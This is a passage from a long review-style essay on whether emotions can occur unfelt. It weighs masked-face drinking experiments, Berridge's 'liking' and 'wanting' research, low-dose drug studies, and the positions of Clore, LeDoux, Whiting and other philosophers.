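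Winkielman and colleagues explain why a hidden smile makes only thirsty people drink more with incentive value, which is roughly how attractive something is to a person at that moment. Thirst raises the incentive value of a drink, an effect that physiologists call alliesthesia. In the first study, thirstier students rated the drink as more delicious before they saw any happy or angry faces. The researchers propose that the hidden face briefly multiplies this value, up or down.

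Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drink is worth 10 units to a thirsty person and 1 unit to someone who isn't thirsty, and that a happy face multiplies this value by 1.4 and an angry face by 0.6. The thirsty person would then value the drink at 14 units after a happy face and 6 after an angry one, a difference of 8. For the other person, the values would be 1.4 and 0.6, a difference of only 0.8, which would be hard to detect in an experiment. If a happy face instead added 4 units and an angry face subtracted 4, the difference would be 8 whether or not the person was thirsty.

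Multipliers of this size fit the pouring results quite well. Applied to the thirsty students' 58 millilitres, they give about 81 after happy faces and 35 after angry ones. The estimates were 79 and 37.

The model fits less well for the students who weren't thirsty. It predicts that they would drink very slightly more after happy faces than after angry ones, but they drank half as much. This difference was not significant and is probably noise. But at 17 millilitres, it was half the size of the difference among very thirsty people, so the measurements must have been quite noisy.

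Berridge later described the effect in terms of "wanting", his word for the motivational pull of a reward. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), he suggests that thirst makes the brain's reward system react more strongly to a drink, and that the unfelt reaction can then strengthen or weaken this response. This fits the second study, where the price people would pay and their desire for more changed, but their ratings of deliciousness did not. It also makes the result a less obvious case of unconscious pleasure, because people can want something more without liking it more, as Berridge has long argued.

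Winkielman and colleagues also have to explain why Öhman's participants felt something and their own didn't. They point out that happy and angry faces are familiar and fairly mild, whereas Öhman showed snakes and spiders to people who were terrified of them. They add that the drink studies used only eight hidden faces before each measurement, and that the male-or-female task may have distracted people from any change in mood. These suggestions are sensible, but most of them also make it more likely that the students had a faint feeling and overlooked it.

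### Could the faces have worked as ideas?

A hidden smile might merely bring the idea of something good to mind, an effect psychologists call semantic priming. A thirsty student with the idea "good" in mind might expect to enjoy an unfamiliar drink and pour a bigger cup. Clore and Stanley Colcombe had suggested that affective priming can work this way. Storbeck and Robinson (2004) raise a similar possibility, noting that unpleasant things may share features, such as being slimy or dark, that set them apart from pleasant ones. An apparent effect of affect could then be "semantic priming in disguise".

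Winkielman and colleagues reply that an active idea of goodness should influence whatever a person judges next, yet mood ratings did not change even when students gave them first. They argue that such an idea should also influence every relevant rating of the drink, including how delicious it is. They also doubt that a cognitive account can easily explain why thirst strengthened the effect while hunger did not.

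Winkielman and Berridge's argument from mood depends on the same null result they use to show there was no feeling. If the mood scales weren't sensitive enough, they could have missed an effect of ideas as easily as a feeling, and both arguments would fail. Winkielman has since acknowledged something close to this, writing with Yekaterina Gogolushko that behaviour may respond more readily than self-reports to both kinds of priming.

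The argument from deliciousness is better. The idea "good" probably applies to deliciousness as naturally as to any other rating, and the incentive account explains why the price students would pay and their desire for more would change instead. With only 29 students, though, the faces may have affected all the ratings a little, with the effect reaching significance on only some of them.

The argument from thirst is the least convincing of the three. Thirsty people are more likely to be thinking about the drink, so an active idea of goodness would attach to it. Hungry people have no particular reason to think about Kool-Aid. The cognitive account can therefore explain the difference between thirst and hunger fairly easily.

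### Words instead of faces

If faces work by activating ideas, words should work at least as well. Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018), in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words on Consumption-Related Behavior*, tested this with 50 students. Each student went through four sets of trials, one each with happy faces, angry faces, positive words and negative words, and received a drink after each set. The faces and words appeared for 10 milliseconds for some students and for 200 milliseconds, long enough to see, for others. The experimenters replaced five other students who said they had seen the hidden items.

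Students drank more after happy faces than after angry ones. They drank about 34 versus 27 millilitres when the faces were shown for 10 milliseconds, and about 41 versus 32 when they were shown for 200 milliseconds. The duration did not detectably change the effect. Words had no reliable effect overall, but thirsty students drank significantly less after positive words than after negative ones.

A second experiment showed 48 students only visible items. Half saw pictures of things such as a dog or a gun, and half saw words for them. Students drank more after pleasant pictures than after unpleasant ones, while words again tended to have the opposite effect. Nearly all the difference between the pictures came from less common objects, for which students drank an average of 44 millilitres after pleasant pictures and 27 after unpleasant ones. For common objects, they drank about 25 millilitres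 either way. Winkielman and Gogolushko report that the effect did not differ significantly between common and less common objects, but a general influence of pleasant pictures ought to have appeared with both.

Neither experiment found an effect on reported mood. The experimenters lost the more detailed mood data from the first one before analyzing them.

The results for words count against the simplest version of the semantic account, which predicts that a positive word should encourage people to drink. But the incentive account does not predict that positive words would make thirsty people drink less, either. Winkielman and Gogolushko admit that their favoured explanations predict only that words would have a weaker effect than pictures, not an opposite one. Zemack-Rugar and colleagues, in *The effects of nonconsciously priming emotion concepts on behavior* (2007), found that unseen words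 for specific negative emotions, such as guilt, affected behaviour differently depending on the emotion. They describe this as activating emotion concepts, which is close to what the semantic account proposes for faces.

If a smile that people can see changes how much they drink without changing their mood, the reaction might go unfelt even when its cause is visible, so the thesis about unfelt reactions would not depend on perfect masking. But people can also take a visible smile as encouragement, without any affective reaction. The result conflicts with Murphy and Zajonc's experiment, where only hidden faces had an effect. The drinking experiment had only about 25 students at each duration, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two.

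The results for thirst are worse for the original account. In the first experiment, thirst strengthened the effect of faces on drinking but not on pouring, although both effects had depended on thirst in 2005. In the second experiment, thirst made no significant difference to either effect. Winkielman and Gogolushko suggest that the students' thirst may have differed between experiments, or that faces may affect motivation more directly than other pictures do. But under the incentive account, thirst gives the drink the value that a face or picture then multiplies, so thirst should matter in both experiments.

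This result also conflicts with the explanation for the missing effect in the later trials of the 2005 study. If a reaction in one direction is hard to reverse, an effect should be hard to find in an experiment that exposes every student to both happy and angry faces, yet this experiment found one. Winkielman and Gogolushko call any conclusion about unconscious emotion from these experiments "tentative", which seems right.

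### Tests in other laboratories

The 2018 experiments came from Winkielman's own laboratory, so they are not an independent replication. The drink studies built on an earlier finding that hidden faces affect how people judge Chinese characters. Other researchers have tested that effect, with mixed results.

In *The affective primacy hypothesis*, Kemps, Erauw and Vandierendonck (1996) repeated Murphy and Zajonc's procedure with additional exposure times. Murphy and Zajonc had found an effect at 4 milliseconds. In the replication, faces had to be shown for at least 30 milliseconds to change how much people liked the characters, and pictures of everyday events for at least 100 milliseconds. Kemps and colleagues concluded that an affective reaction needs more processing than Zajonc thought.

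The harshest criticism comes from the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, in Replication Index's *Unconscious emotions mindless citations of questionable evidence* (2021). He notes that the hidden-face condition in Murphy and Zajonc's first study had only 16 participants. Ratings averaged 3.46 after smiles and 2.70 after scowls, and both control conditions averaged 3.06, almost exactly midway between the two. All four comparisons with the controls were only just significant. Results this neat are unlikely with so few people, and Schimmack suspects selective reporting. He also tried and failed to produce related effects with hidden pictures of beautiful beaches and dirty toilets. A reader replied that at least five attempts to closely replicate the original methods had also failed.

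None of this proves that the original result was wrong. Neat numbers can occur by chance, and the failures that Schimmack and his reader describe are unpublished, so nobody else can check how well they were done. Some other research also supports the result. Winkielman and colleagues cite an experiment by Mark Rotteveel and others in which people frowned more at characters that followed hidden angry faces than at those that followed hidden happy ones. In experiments that hid faces with a different method, continuous flash suppression, people judged a neutral face more trustworthy when it appeared with an unseen smile than with an unseen scowl.

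Still, a small and doubtful effect on characters gives little reason to expect a very large effect on drinking. Winkielman and colleagues argue that the students' reactions can't have been too weak to feel, because they were strong enough to change how much the students poured and drank. That argument depends on the estimated size of the effect, which may be too large, since small experiments that reach significance tend to exaggerate effects.

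Shevrin, Panksepp and colleagues (2012) tested the thesis differently in *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence*. Howard Shevrin thought that affect could be unconscious and Jaak Panksepp thought it could not, so they designed the experiments together. They showed pleasant and unpleasant words under conditions meant to prevent participants from detecting any stimulus. This was a stricter standard than in the drink studies, whose visibility test the researchers criticise. After each block of words, participants rated how pleasant, aroused and powerful they felt.

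The hidden words did not change how pleasant or aroused people felt. But people felt more powerful when the words switched from unpleasant to pleasant, and less powerful when they switched the other way. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment. Shevrin and colleagues could not agree on whether an unconscious good-or-bad reaction had become conscious as a feeling of power, or whether the words had influenced people as ideas, without any unconscious affect.

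Either way, the result is a reason for caution about the first drink study, which asked only about pleasantness and arousal. A hidden stimulus can apparently change how people feel without changing either of those. The second drink study is less open to this problem because its list of adjectives included "strong", and ratings of that word were almost identical after happy and angry faces.

### Winkielman's later interpretation

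Winkielman now takes seriously the possibility that part of the effect was conscious. Zhang and Winkielman suggest that the hidden faces may have changed how good the drink itself seemed. Parents who find their baby charming experience the charm as a quality of the baby, not as their own warm feeling projected onto it. Similarly, a student might find the drink more appealing and still truthfully report no change in mood.

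The 2005 results support this only in part. Zhang and Winkielman write that students rated the drink more favourably after happy faces, which is true of their ratings of its price and of how much more they wanted. But the students did not rate it as more delicious, and we would most expect that rating to change if the drink itself had seemed better.

Zhang and Winkielman leave open whether the faces changed conscious perception at all, and say that strong claims about unconscious affect need careful tests and replication. If their suggestion is right, the students may have had no separate feeling to report, but their experience still included something positive or negative. The drink studies would then show that affect can influence people without a noticeable change in mood, which is a weaker claim than saying that affect can occur without being felt.

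## Berridge's further case: pleasure reactions without felt pleasure

The case for unfelt affect is weakened by its heavy dependence on a mood scale that showed no change. Kent Berridge has other evidence, from research on how rats and infants react to sugar. Berridge and Winkielman (2003), in *What is an unconscious emotion*, used it to argue that a masked smile is just one way to trigger a basic positive reaction, and that this reaction can occur without any experience.

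They call the reaction "liking", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from ordinary liking, which people feel. On their account, systems deep in the brain produce "liking", especially the nucleus accumbens (a small structure near the base of the forebrain) and its connections. Separate systems produce awareness. Normally the two sets of systems interact and the person feels pleasure. Sometimes they don't interact, and "liking" can then still change what the person does, although the person feels nothing.

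In a footnote to their 2004 article, Winkielman and Berridge define "liking" as an unconscious reaction. Taken literally, this settles the disputed question by definition, and Frijda's use of "affect" settles it the opposite way. It is safer to define "liking" by how researchers measure it and then ask whether anyone feels it.

### Faces made at sweet and bitter tastes

Researchers measure "liking" with the taste reactivity test, in which they put a solution in an animal's mouth and count its facial reactions. Rats lick their lips and stick out their tongues at sweet tastes, and they gape and shake their heads at bitter ones. Monkeys, apes and human infants make similar faces.

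These reactions appear very early in life. *Behavioral displays to gustatory stimuli in newborn rat pups* reports an experiment on 90 rats in their first four days of life. Researchers placed single drops on the pups' lips and recorded each pup for a minute. The drops were water or one of two strengths of sucrose, saccharin, citric acid or quinine. Five judges, who did not know which drop a pup had received, agreed that some movements went with particular tastes.

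*Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities and intensities* describes a similar test with 23 human newborns, who tasted water, sucrose and two bitter substances, quinine and urea. Some facial movements occurred with every liquid, but others were associated with one kind of taste and became more common when the solution was stronger. The people coding the videotapes did not know what the babies had tasted, so they could not have recorded a smile just because they expected one.

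In 1973, Jacob Steiner described infants born with anencephaly, a malformation that had left them with a brainstem but no cortex and almost none of the rest of the forebrain. They had no nucleus accumbens or amygdala, but sugar still made them suck their lips and smile, and bitter tastes made them gape and wrinkle their noses.

These faces may not express affect. Steiner called the newborn's response a "gustofacial reflex", and a reflex, like a knee jerk, need not involve any good-or-bad reaction. Winkielman, Berridge and Sher (2011), in *Emotion, Consciousness, and Social Behavior*, agree that reflexes don't count as affect. They say an affective reaction requires the organism to assess something as good or bad, and the assessment must produce a temporary state in which several components change together, including hormones, heart and muscles, with a smile as only one component.

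The evidence from rats is better on this point. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe rats that licked their lips at a sweet taste but gaped at it after learning to associate it with something unpleasant. The sugar was the same, so their reactions must have depended on what they had learned about the taste and not only on its chemistry. But these rats still had a cortex, and the reactions of the infants without one may have been much closer to a reflex.

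### Where drugs increase "liking"

To find out which parts of the brain produce "liking", researchers inject a tiny amount of a drug into one spot in a rat's brain, give the rat a sweet solution and count its lip licks and tongue movements again. If the rat makes more of them than it does without the drug, the drug has increased "liking" at that spot.

Only a few small areas work this way, and researchers call them hedonic hotspots. One takes up about a quarter of the medial shell of the nucleus accumbens, and drugs that activate opioid receptors there increase "liking". Another is in the rear half of the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the accumbens. The ventral pallidum also seems necessary for the normal reaction, since rats with damage there gape even at sugar. Drugs that act on benzodiazepine receptors increase "liking" when researchers inject them into the parabrachial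 nucleus, a brainstem relay for taste and signals from the internal organs.

In 2004 Winkielman and Berridge wrote that the most effective known ways to enhance "liking" all involved structures below the cortex. They took this as a reason to think that the reaction might not be accessible to awareness. That description of the brain is now out of date, because *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, published in 2026, also lists hotspots in two parts of the cortex, the orbitofrontal cortex and the insula. The orbitofrontal hotspot complicates the original argument. Winkielman and Berridge, writing with Sher, connect that region with felt pleasure because its activity in brain scans follows changes in how pleasant people find a food as they become full.

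The deep hotspots are connected to the cortex. The ventral pallidum sends signals to the prefrontal cortex through the thalamus, so a drug injected there could change activity in both places. The injections show where researchers can increase "liking", but not that the rest of the brain is unaffected.

Nobody can map these sites in the same way in people, but experimenters can give volunteers an opioid and ask what they feel. In *Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood*, volunteers took morphine or a placebo, went through a stressful task and then worked for gentle strokes on the skin. Those on morphine said they wanted the most pleasant kind of stroking more than the placebo group did, but did not say they liked it more. Morphine taken this way reaches the whole brain, so the result is a poor test of the hotspots. It does suggest that the effect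 of opioids on a rat's facial reactions may not be a good guide to their effect on a person's pleasure.

### "Liking" and "wanting"

Berridge began to separate "liking" from "wanting" after an unexpected experimental result. In the 1980s, most researchers, including Berridge, thought that the brain chemical dopamine caused pleasure. If so, blocking it should have reduced rats' "liking" for sugar, but it did not.

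Destroying the dopamine system did not change "liking" either. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the neighbouring striatum never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, and would have starved if left alone. Yet when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as normal rats did. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food and eat more of it, but did not increase "liking".

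Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "wanting", or incentive salience, which is the pull that rewards and things associated with them exert on behaviour. This differs from a considered desire, because someone can feel drawn to a cigarette while hoping never to smoke again.

The distinction has some support in humans. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which drugs that suppress dopamine reduced how much people wanted a reward but not how much they liked it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about such things. But these ratings are reports of felt pleasure, and they match the rats' facial reactions well, which suggests that "liking" and felt liking usually occur together.

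The ratings from the single-sip study suggest that the drink studies measured "wanting" rather than "liking", since ratings of deliciousness did not change. Berridge seems to have adopted this interpretation. The 2003 article presented the result as unconscious "liking", whereas Robinson and Berridge present it as unconscious incentive salience.

The two descriptions are compatible if the reaction has two steps. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) proposed that an unfelt positive reaction to the smile interacts with the motivation to drink. The first step would be "liking" and the second "wanting". The students' behaviour would then be direct evidence only of the second step, and the first would be an inference. A more direct test of "liking" would be to film people's faces as they sip, as researchers do with infants.

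The inference is not safe, because "wanting" can rise for reasons unrelated to pleasure. According to Robinson and Berridge, stress, hunger, excitement and drug withdrawal can all strengthen it in people whose dopamine systems have been sensitized by drugs. So a person may drink more without having had a positive reaction to anything. The happy and angry faces did push the students' drinking in different directions, so their brains must have distinguished the two, but not necessarily through the process that makes a rat lick its lips.

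### Working for doses too low to feel

Rats and newborns cannot say whether they feel pleasure. Drug users can, which makes them a useful test.

In work published in 1992, Marian Fischman and Richard Foltin let cocaine users earn injections into a vein by pressing one of two buttons. On one day, one button gave a very low dose of cocaine and the other gave only salt water. The dose had no detectable effect on the users' hearts or blood pressure, and they reported no pleasure or arousal. They said both buttons were worthless, yet they kept pressing the cocaine button more than the other. Fischman said they often insisted they had been trying the two equally. In similar experiments in the same laboratory, volunteers reliably chose 4 milligrams of cocaine over salt water even when each injection required 200 taps, which shows that the preference was more than idle button-pressing.

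In *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts* (1991), Lamb, Preston and colleagues found something similar with five former heroin users. The participants had to press a lever 3,000 times for each injection of morphine, and each dose was available once every weekday for a week.

| Dose of morphine | Who kept working for it | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| None (placebo) | Nobody | (comparison) |
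| 3.75 mg | Four of five | No difference from placebo |
| 7.5 and 15 mg | All five | Inconsistent effects |
| 30 mg | All five | Liked it and identified it as "dope" |

People worked hard for the lowest dose, making three thousand presses, even though they felt nothing from it. They stopped working for the placebo, which came with the same lights and the same needle, so neither of those can explain why they kept pressing for the lowest dose.

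*Intranasal cocaine functions as reinforcer on a progressive ratio schedule in humans* provides a more recent example. Eight cocaine users chose between sniffing a dose and earning 25 cents, and each reward became harder to earn as they went on. They worked harder for cocaine than for placebo, although their ratings and physical responses did not differ significantly between the two.

In a study with five or eight participants, a result that is "not significantly different" is weak evidence that a pleasure was unfelt. A slight feeling that only some participants had, or that varied from day to day, could easily produce no significant difference. The timing of the questionnaires is another problem. In one version of the cocaine procedure, users filled them in after they had earned an injection but before they received it, so their answers described what was left of the previous dose. Experienced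 users say that the best part of cocaine is the first rush. They might have felt a faint rush and found nothing to report a few minutes later.

The users Fischman described were wrong about which button they had been pressing. Their mistake makes it more plausible that something outside their awareness was guiding them, but it also makes their reports less reliable, because people who misreport their own button presses might misreport a slight feeling too.

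Very low doses of morphine may also be fairly weak motivators. Heishman, Schuh and Schuster (2000), in *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, let five men choose between working for morphine and working for money. When the pay for each completed round rose from one dollar to two, the men worked less for the lowest dose they had previously been willing to work for, but no less for the highest.

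Robinson and Berridge interpret the low-dose studies as showing "wanting" without conscious pleasure or conscious desire for the chosen drug. That seems the most natural reading, and the studies are probably the best human examples of motivation that people cannot report. But they are poor evidence for unconscious "liking", because nobody measured a pleasure reaction. Berridge's case therefore lacks subjects who clearly show "liking" and also say they feel no pleasure, since the clear "liking" reactions come from rats and newborns, who cannot report what they feel.

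### Does feeling need a cortex?

The infants without a cortex are supposed to fill this gap. If a brainstem can produce "liking" but cannot feel, then "liking" can occur unfelt. Steiner's observations support the first premise, at least if the infants' facial expressions were more than reflexes. They don't support the second, because they show only that smiling at sugar does not require a cortex, and enjoying it still might.

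Winkielman and Berridge also argue that fish and reptiles react to good and bad events, and that the ability to feel probably evolved later. They could be right, but anyone who thinks feeling depends on ancient parts of the brain will think it evolved much earlier, so the argument assumes much of what it is meant to prove.

Several neuroscientists do think this, including Jaak Panksepp, who worked with Shevrin on the hidden-word experiments. He argued that raw emotional feelings arise below the cortex. Electrical stimulation of certain deep brain sites makes animals behave as if they were enraged, afraid or eager, and they will work to turn the current on or to escape it. People stimulated at similar sites sometimes report intense emotion. Panksepp thought the same circuits were more likely to produce feelings in other mammals too than in humans alone.

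Bjorn Merker made a related case in 2007, drawing on children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres but the brainstem is largely intact. He spent a week with five families and saw children who were alert, smiled and laughed, fussed when unhappy, and seemed to prefer certain people and tunes. He argued that the upper brainstem brings together what an animal perceives, what it needs and what it can do, and that this is enough for a simple form of consciousness. Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist who worked with Panksepp, goes further and treats feeling as the basic form of consciousness, arising in the upper brainstem. He points out that small injuries there can put a person in a coma, while people can lose large areas of cortex and remain awake and emotional.

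None of this proves that a brainstem can feel. Injury to the upper brainstem might end consciousness by removing something the cortex needs in order to work. Many children with hydranencephaly also have some remnants of cortex. And Merker's evidence is of much the same kind as Steiner's. When a child without a working cortex smiles, an observer could conclude either that smiling does not require feeling or that feeling does not require a cortex.

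Patients in a vegetative state raise the same difficulty. They usually have widespread damage to the cortex or its connections, and they wake and sleep, but doctors judge them to be unaware. Winkielman, Berridge and Sher describe one who responded to loud noises, feeding and bathing by clenching his teeth, stiffening and making a high-pitched noise like a scream of rage, while his skin flushed and his blood pressure rose. Several systems changed together, so by their criteria his response looks much more like affect than an infant's smile does. They take it as an example of emotional behaviour without awareness. Panksepp or Solms could say that the man was furious and could show it only through these reactions.

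Berridge no longer relies on a simple division between a cortex that feels and deeper structures that do not. In 2011 Winkielman and colleagues called that view "probably over-simplistic", arguing that activity in the cortex can be unconscious too. In one study, painful stimulation activated the primary sensory cortex of vegetative patients but not the wider network it activated in healthy people. They suggested that conscious emotion comes from the cortex and the deeper structures acting on each other. This account is more plausible than the simple division, but it does not settle the case of the infants, since Merker would deny that the cortex is needed at all.

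In their 2024 article, Robinson and Berridge base their case for unconscious "wanting" largely on people who could be asked what they felt, such as the cocaine and morphine users and the students who saw hidden faces. Readers can assess that evidence without deciding what a brainstem can feel, but they have to trust people who say they felt nothing.

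## The opposing view: an emotion must be felt

If the drug users and the thirsty students really felt nothing, as they reported, the American psychologist Gerald Clore would deny that they had an emotion. His 1994 essay "Why Emotions Are Never Unconscious" treats feeling as necessary for emotion. It isn't sufficient, since people also feel hungry or tired, and neither is an emotion. In earlier work on the English vocabulary of emotion, Clore, Andrew Ortony and Mark Foss had concluded that emotion words refer to internal mental states focused on affect, and on this view a racing heart may be a sign of fear but isn't the emotion itself.

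Clore accepts that people may not know what set an emotion off and are mostly unaware of the appraisal, the process that evaluates an event as good or bad for them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cognition Colored by Emotion*, a report on one of his lectures, describes his view that these processes make us "strangers to ourselves" and that everyday feelings give us information about them. Someone deciding whether to rent a flat can ask "How do I feel about it?" and learn the result of an unconscious evaluation. An appraisal that produces no feeling cannot inform them this way.

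Clore can therefore accept the snake and spider results without difficulty. The picture was unseen and the appraisal unconscious, but the participants felt uneasy.

But his account of what feelings are for doesn't show that every emotion must be felt. A heart that fails to pump is still a heart, and a reaction might change what someone does without informing them of anything. Winkielman and Berridge even support their argument from the Chinese characters by citing Clore's essay for the finding that people told to disregard their feelings usually stop relying on them in their judgements.

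### LeDoux's two systems

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux spent many years studying how rats detect and respond to threats. In *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, LeDoux and Brown (2017) define fear as "the conscious feeling one has when in danger". They describe the amygdala as part of a "defensive survival circuit", rejecting its common description as the hub of a fear circuit. This circuit detects threats and produces responses such as freezing and sweating, but they do not count its activity as fear. They argue that the feeling comes from networks in the cortex that also handle attention and working memory. LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine had proposed a similar "two-system framework" in 2016.

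Part of the evidence is that people's reports of fear often don't match their behaviour and bodily responses, which would be odd if one circuit produced all of them. LeDoux and Brown add that people with amygdala damage lose bodily responses to threat but can still feel afraid. However, they are inconsistent about how much the damage affects that feeling. At one point they write that it does not interfere with the conscious experience of fear, and later they predict that it should mute the feeling but not eliminate it.

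They also overstate the evidence from masking. They write that people who see masked threats do not report fear, even when told to examine their experience, and cite one experiment, by Bornemann, Winkielman and van der Meer. But Öhman and Soares found that fearful participants reported feeling worse after masked pictures of the animal they feared.

LeDoux and Brown's explanation of the feeling is a version of the higher-order theory of consciousness. According to this theory, a mental state is conscious only if the brain also represents that state. Seeing a snake is not enough for a conscious experience of it, because the brain must also represent the seeing. For a snake at someone's feet, their account runs roughly as follows:

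1. The visual cortex represents the snake, and memory adds facts about snakes, such as that they can cause harm. Working memory combines these, but the person isn't yet conscious of them.
2. The brain forms a further representation of that combined representation, and the person becomes aware that something dangerous is there.
3. If the representation includes stored knowledge about the self, the person is aware of being the one in danger.
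4. If it also includes a "fear schema", which is the person's learned knowledge about fear, the person feels afraid. Signals from the aroused brain and body usually contribute.

LeDoux and Brown summarise the role of the third step as "no self, no emotion". But they consider the bodily signals optional. Someone can dread death or the meaninglessness of life without any defensive response, and LeDoux and Brown count this dread as fear too.

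LeDoux has since developed a model with several levels. In a paper quoted on Stephen Downes's website, he distinguishes three forms of consciousness: awareness of oneself over time, awareness of facts, and an implicit awareness of the world that he calls "anoetic". If an anoetic state feels like something, a person might have a dim experience of a threat that falls short of fear. Participants in masking experiments could then have this experience rather than feeling either afraid or nothing.

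### The snakes and spiders again

On LeDoux's account, the mask in the 1994 experiment stopped the picture of the snake from reaching the later stages of this process. The amygdala could still receive a signal by another route, through the thalamus, and set off sweating, which LeDoux considers a defensive response. If a participant sweated but felt nothing, then on this view no fear occurred, conscious or unconscious.

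He then has to explain why people who could not identify the snakes said they felt uneasy. LeDoux and Brown suggest that bodily arousal, or a vague sense of threat, may be enough to activate the whole fear schema. A nervous participant with electrodes on one hand might notice a flutter in the chest and experience it as fear. LeDoux and Brown similarly explain the vague fear that people report when doctors electrically stimulate the amygdala.

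Most of this is compatible with Öhman's theory, although LeDoux would not call Öhman's module a *fear* module. The two accounts may differ on what happens when people misinterpret their own arousal. For example, spider-fearful participants could be told that a strong coffee will make their hearts race. On LeDoux's account, they might then sweat as much as before at masked spiders but report less fear, because they have another explanation for the arousal. Öhman and Mineka hold that the fear response runs its course whatever the person believes, so they have less reason to expect the feeling to weaken.

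LeDoux now says that emotions can never be unconscious, which looks like a reversal of his 1996 book, *The Emotional Brain*. In support of unconscious emotion, Winkielman and Berridge cite the book's claims that conscious feelings evolved late and that structures below the cortex contain most of the circuitry for a basic fear reaction.

LeDoux has changed his vocabulary more than his theory. LeDoux and Brown cite his 1996 book as an example of the fear-circuit view they reject, but also as support for their own claim that the amygdala processes threats nonconsciously. LeDoux (2015) says he has long separated the processes that detect threats from those that create feelings, so that he could study threat detection in animals without deciding what they feel. But calling the detection system a fear system encouraged people to assume that it produced the feeling. LeDoux (2014) calls the meaning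 of "fear" in conditioning research "a moving target", noting that the behaviourists went on studying fear after they had excluded consciousness from psychology. Winkielman and Berridge can therefore still use most of the brain evidence they took from the book, even though LeDoux now rejects the term "unconscious emotion" for what it shows.

### Is fear anything more than how it feels?

Philosophers have tried to show that feeling is essential to emotion without simply defining it that way. Whiting, in *Consciousness and Emotion*, favours what he calls the "constitution view", on which fear is nothing more than its edgy, unpleasant feel, so unfelt fear is impossible. He contrasts this with the view that fear is like a bruise, which usually hurts but could exist without hurting. On that view, there could be unfelt fear.

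He asks readers to wait until they are next afraid, attend to the fear, and then attend to how the fear feels. He expects them to find that their attention doesn't move, because they were attending to the same thing both times.

People may find no gap between fear and the feeling of fear in any fear they examine, but they can introspect only on emotions they are conscious of. Someone who had only come across water as ice might similarly think that water must be hard. Whiting acknowledges that introspection may be unable to settle what emotions are, and says only that his "money is on" there being no unconscious ones.

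The constitution view also leads Whiting to a conclusion that many scientists would not accept, that emotions can't be brain states or bodily states, though they may depend on both. He argues that nothing about how an emotion feels is hidden from the person who has it, whereas the atomic make-up of a brain state is hidden. LeDoux and Brown describe emotions as states of cortical circuits, so they could not defend their own conclusion this way.

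The philosopher Anthony Hatzimoysis (2007), in *The case against unconscious emotions*, asks what could count as evidence of unfelt fear. Supporters of unconscious emotion say that nobody could become aware of fear in the few milliseconds that a masked picture is shown. Hatzimoysis replies that if fear cannot occur in so short a time, there was no fear to be unaware of. If it can, he argues, the evidence for it must be a bodily change, such as a change in skin conductance, and other things can cause bodily changes too. A rough jumper or a draught, for example, might raise the hair on someone's skin.

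Hatzimoysis's claim about timing is mistaken because the reaction to a picture can last much longer than the picture itself. The point about bodily changes is stronger, since only the participants' own ratings make it reasonable to call the 1994 reaction fear.

A convincing case of unfelt fear would need several signs together, such as a stronger startle reflex, a frown and an urge to get away, in someone who sincerely reports no feeling. Hatzimoysis doesn't rule out such a case, because he says only that skin conductance isn't enough "in the absence of any other relevant considerations".

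He also discusses alexithymia, a condition in which people have great difficulty identifying or describing their emotions. They may still feel those emotions, since a person can have an experience without having a name for it. This is a good reply to anyone who uses alexithymia as proof of unconscious emotion, but it applies less well to the first drink study, where students only had to say how pleasant or unpleasant they felt.

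### Feelings that people fail to notice

Whiting gives two replies to the drink studies. He slightly misdescribes their results when he says that happy faces made the drink seem more pleasant, because ratings of how delicious it was did not change.

One of his suggestions is that the hidden faces altered behaviour directly, without any emotion or appraisal. But if the students' brains classed the happy faces as good and the angry ones as bad, this "direct" influence is very close to what Winkielman and Berridge call an unfelt affective reaction.

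His other suggestion is more plausible. The students may have felt changes too slight or brief to notice, but which still affected how much they drank. Whiting points out that young children feel emotions without being able to reflect on or form beliefs about them. Adults could sometimes be in the same position.

LeDoux and Brown would have trouble accepting this reply. They write, "If you are not aware that you are afraid, you are not afraid." They allow that people can notice a feeling without deliberately examining it, but they think an experience that a person cannot access at all is hard to verify or falsify.

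They even say that people cannot be mistaken about which emotion they are feeling. Whiting accepts that they can, as when a bereaved husband thought he was angry at the unfairness of life and later realised he was angry with his spouse for dying. Whiting and LeDoux both say that emotions are always conscious, but Whiting defends this by allowing for feelings that LeDoux would not recognise.

### Philosophers who accept unfelt emotions

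Michael Lacewing, in *Do unconscious emotions involve unconscious feelings?* (2007), sorts philosophers' explanations of unconscious emotion by whether they involve conscious feelings, unconscious feelings or no feelings. Whiting's unnoticed feelings count as conscious in this scheme, though he would not call the emotion itself unconscious. An "unconscious feeling" sounds like a contradiction, but a headache can seem to continue while someone is too absorbed in a film to notice it, though one could equally say that the headache stopped hurting for a while.

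Jesse Prinz draws on James's theory to argue that an emotion can occur without being felt. He agrees with James that emotions are perceptions of patterned changes in the body. When such a perception is conscious, it is a feeling. But a person can also perceive a bodily change unconsciously, and Prinz says the emotion is then unfelt. He has to give up only James's assumption that people feel every bodily change at least dimly.

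This is an appealing way to repair James's theory, but it requires the brain to perceive the bodily change, so a change that someone fails to report is not enough. The people in Katkin's experiment who were bad at detecting their heartbeats might have had an unfelt emotion in Prinz's sense, or their brains might have registered little of what their bodies were doing.

In *Against Emotions as Feelings*, Díaz describes an emotion as an attitude that treats something as relevant to the person, and thinks such an attitude need not feel like anything. Sizer, in *What Feelings Can't Do*, argues that feelings cannot do the causal and explanatory work that theories assign to emotions and moods. If she is right, feeling is a poor choice for the defining feature of emotion. For example, explaining why a frightened man avoids a bridge may require referring to a state that makes him avoid it, whether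 or not he feels that state at the time.

### Anger that lasts for years

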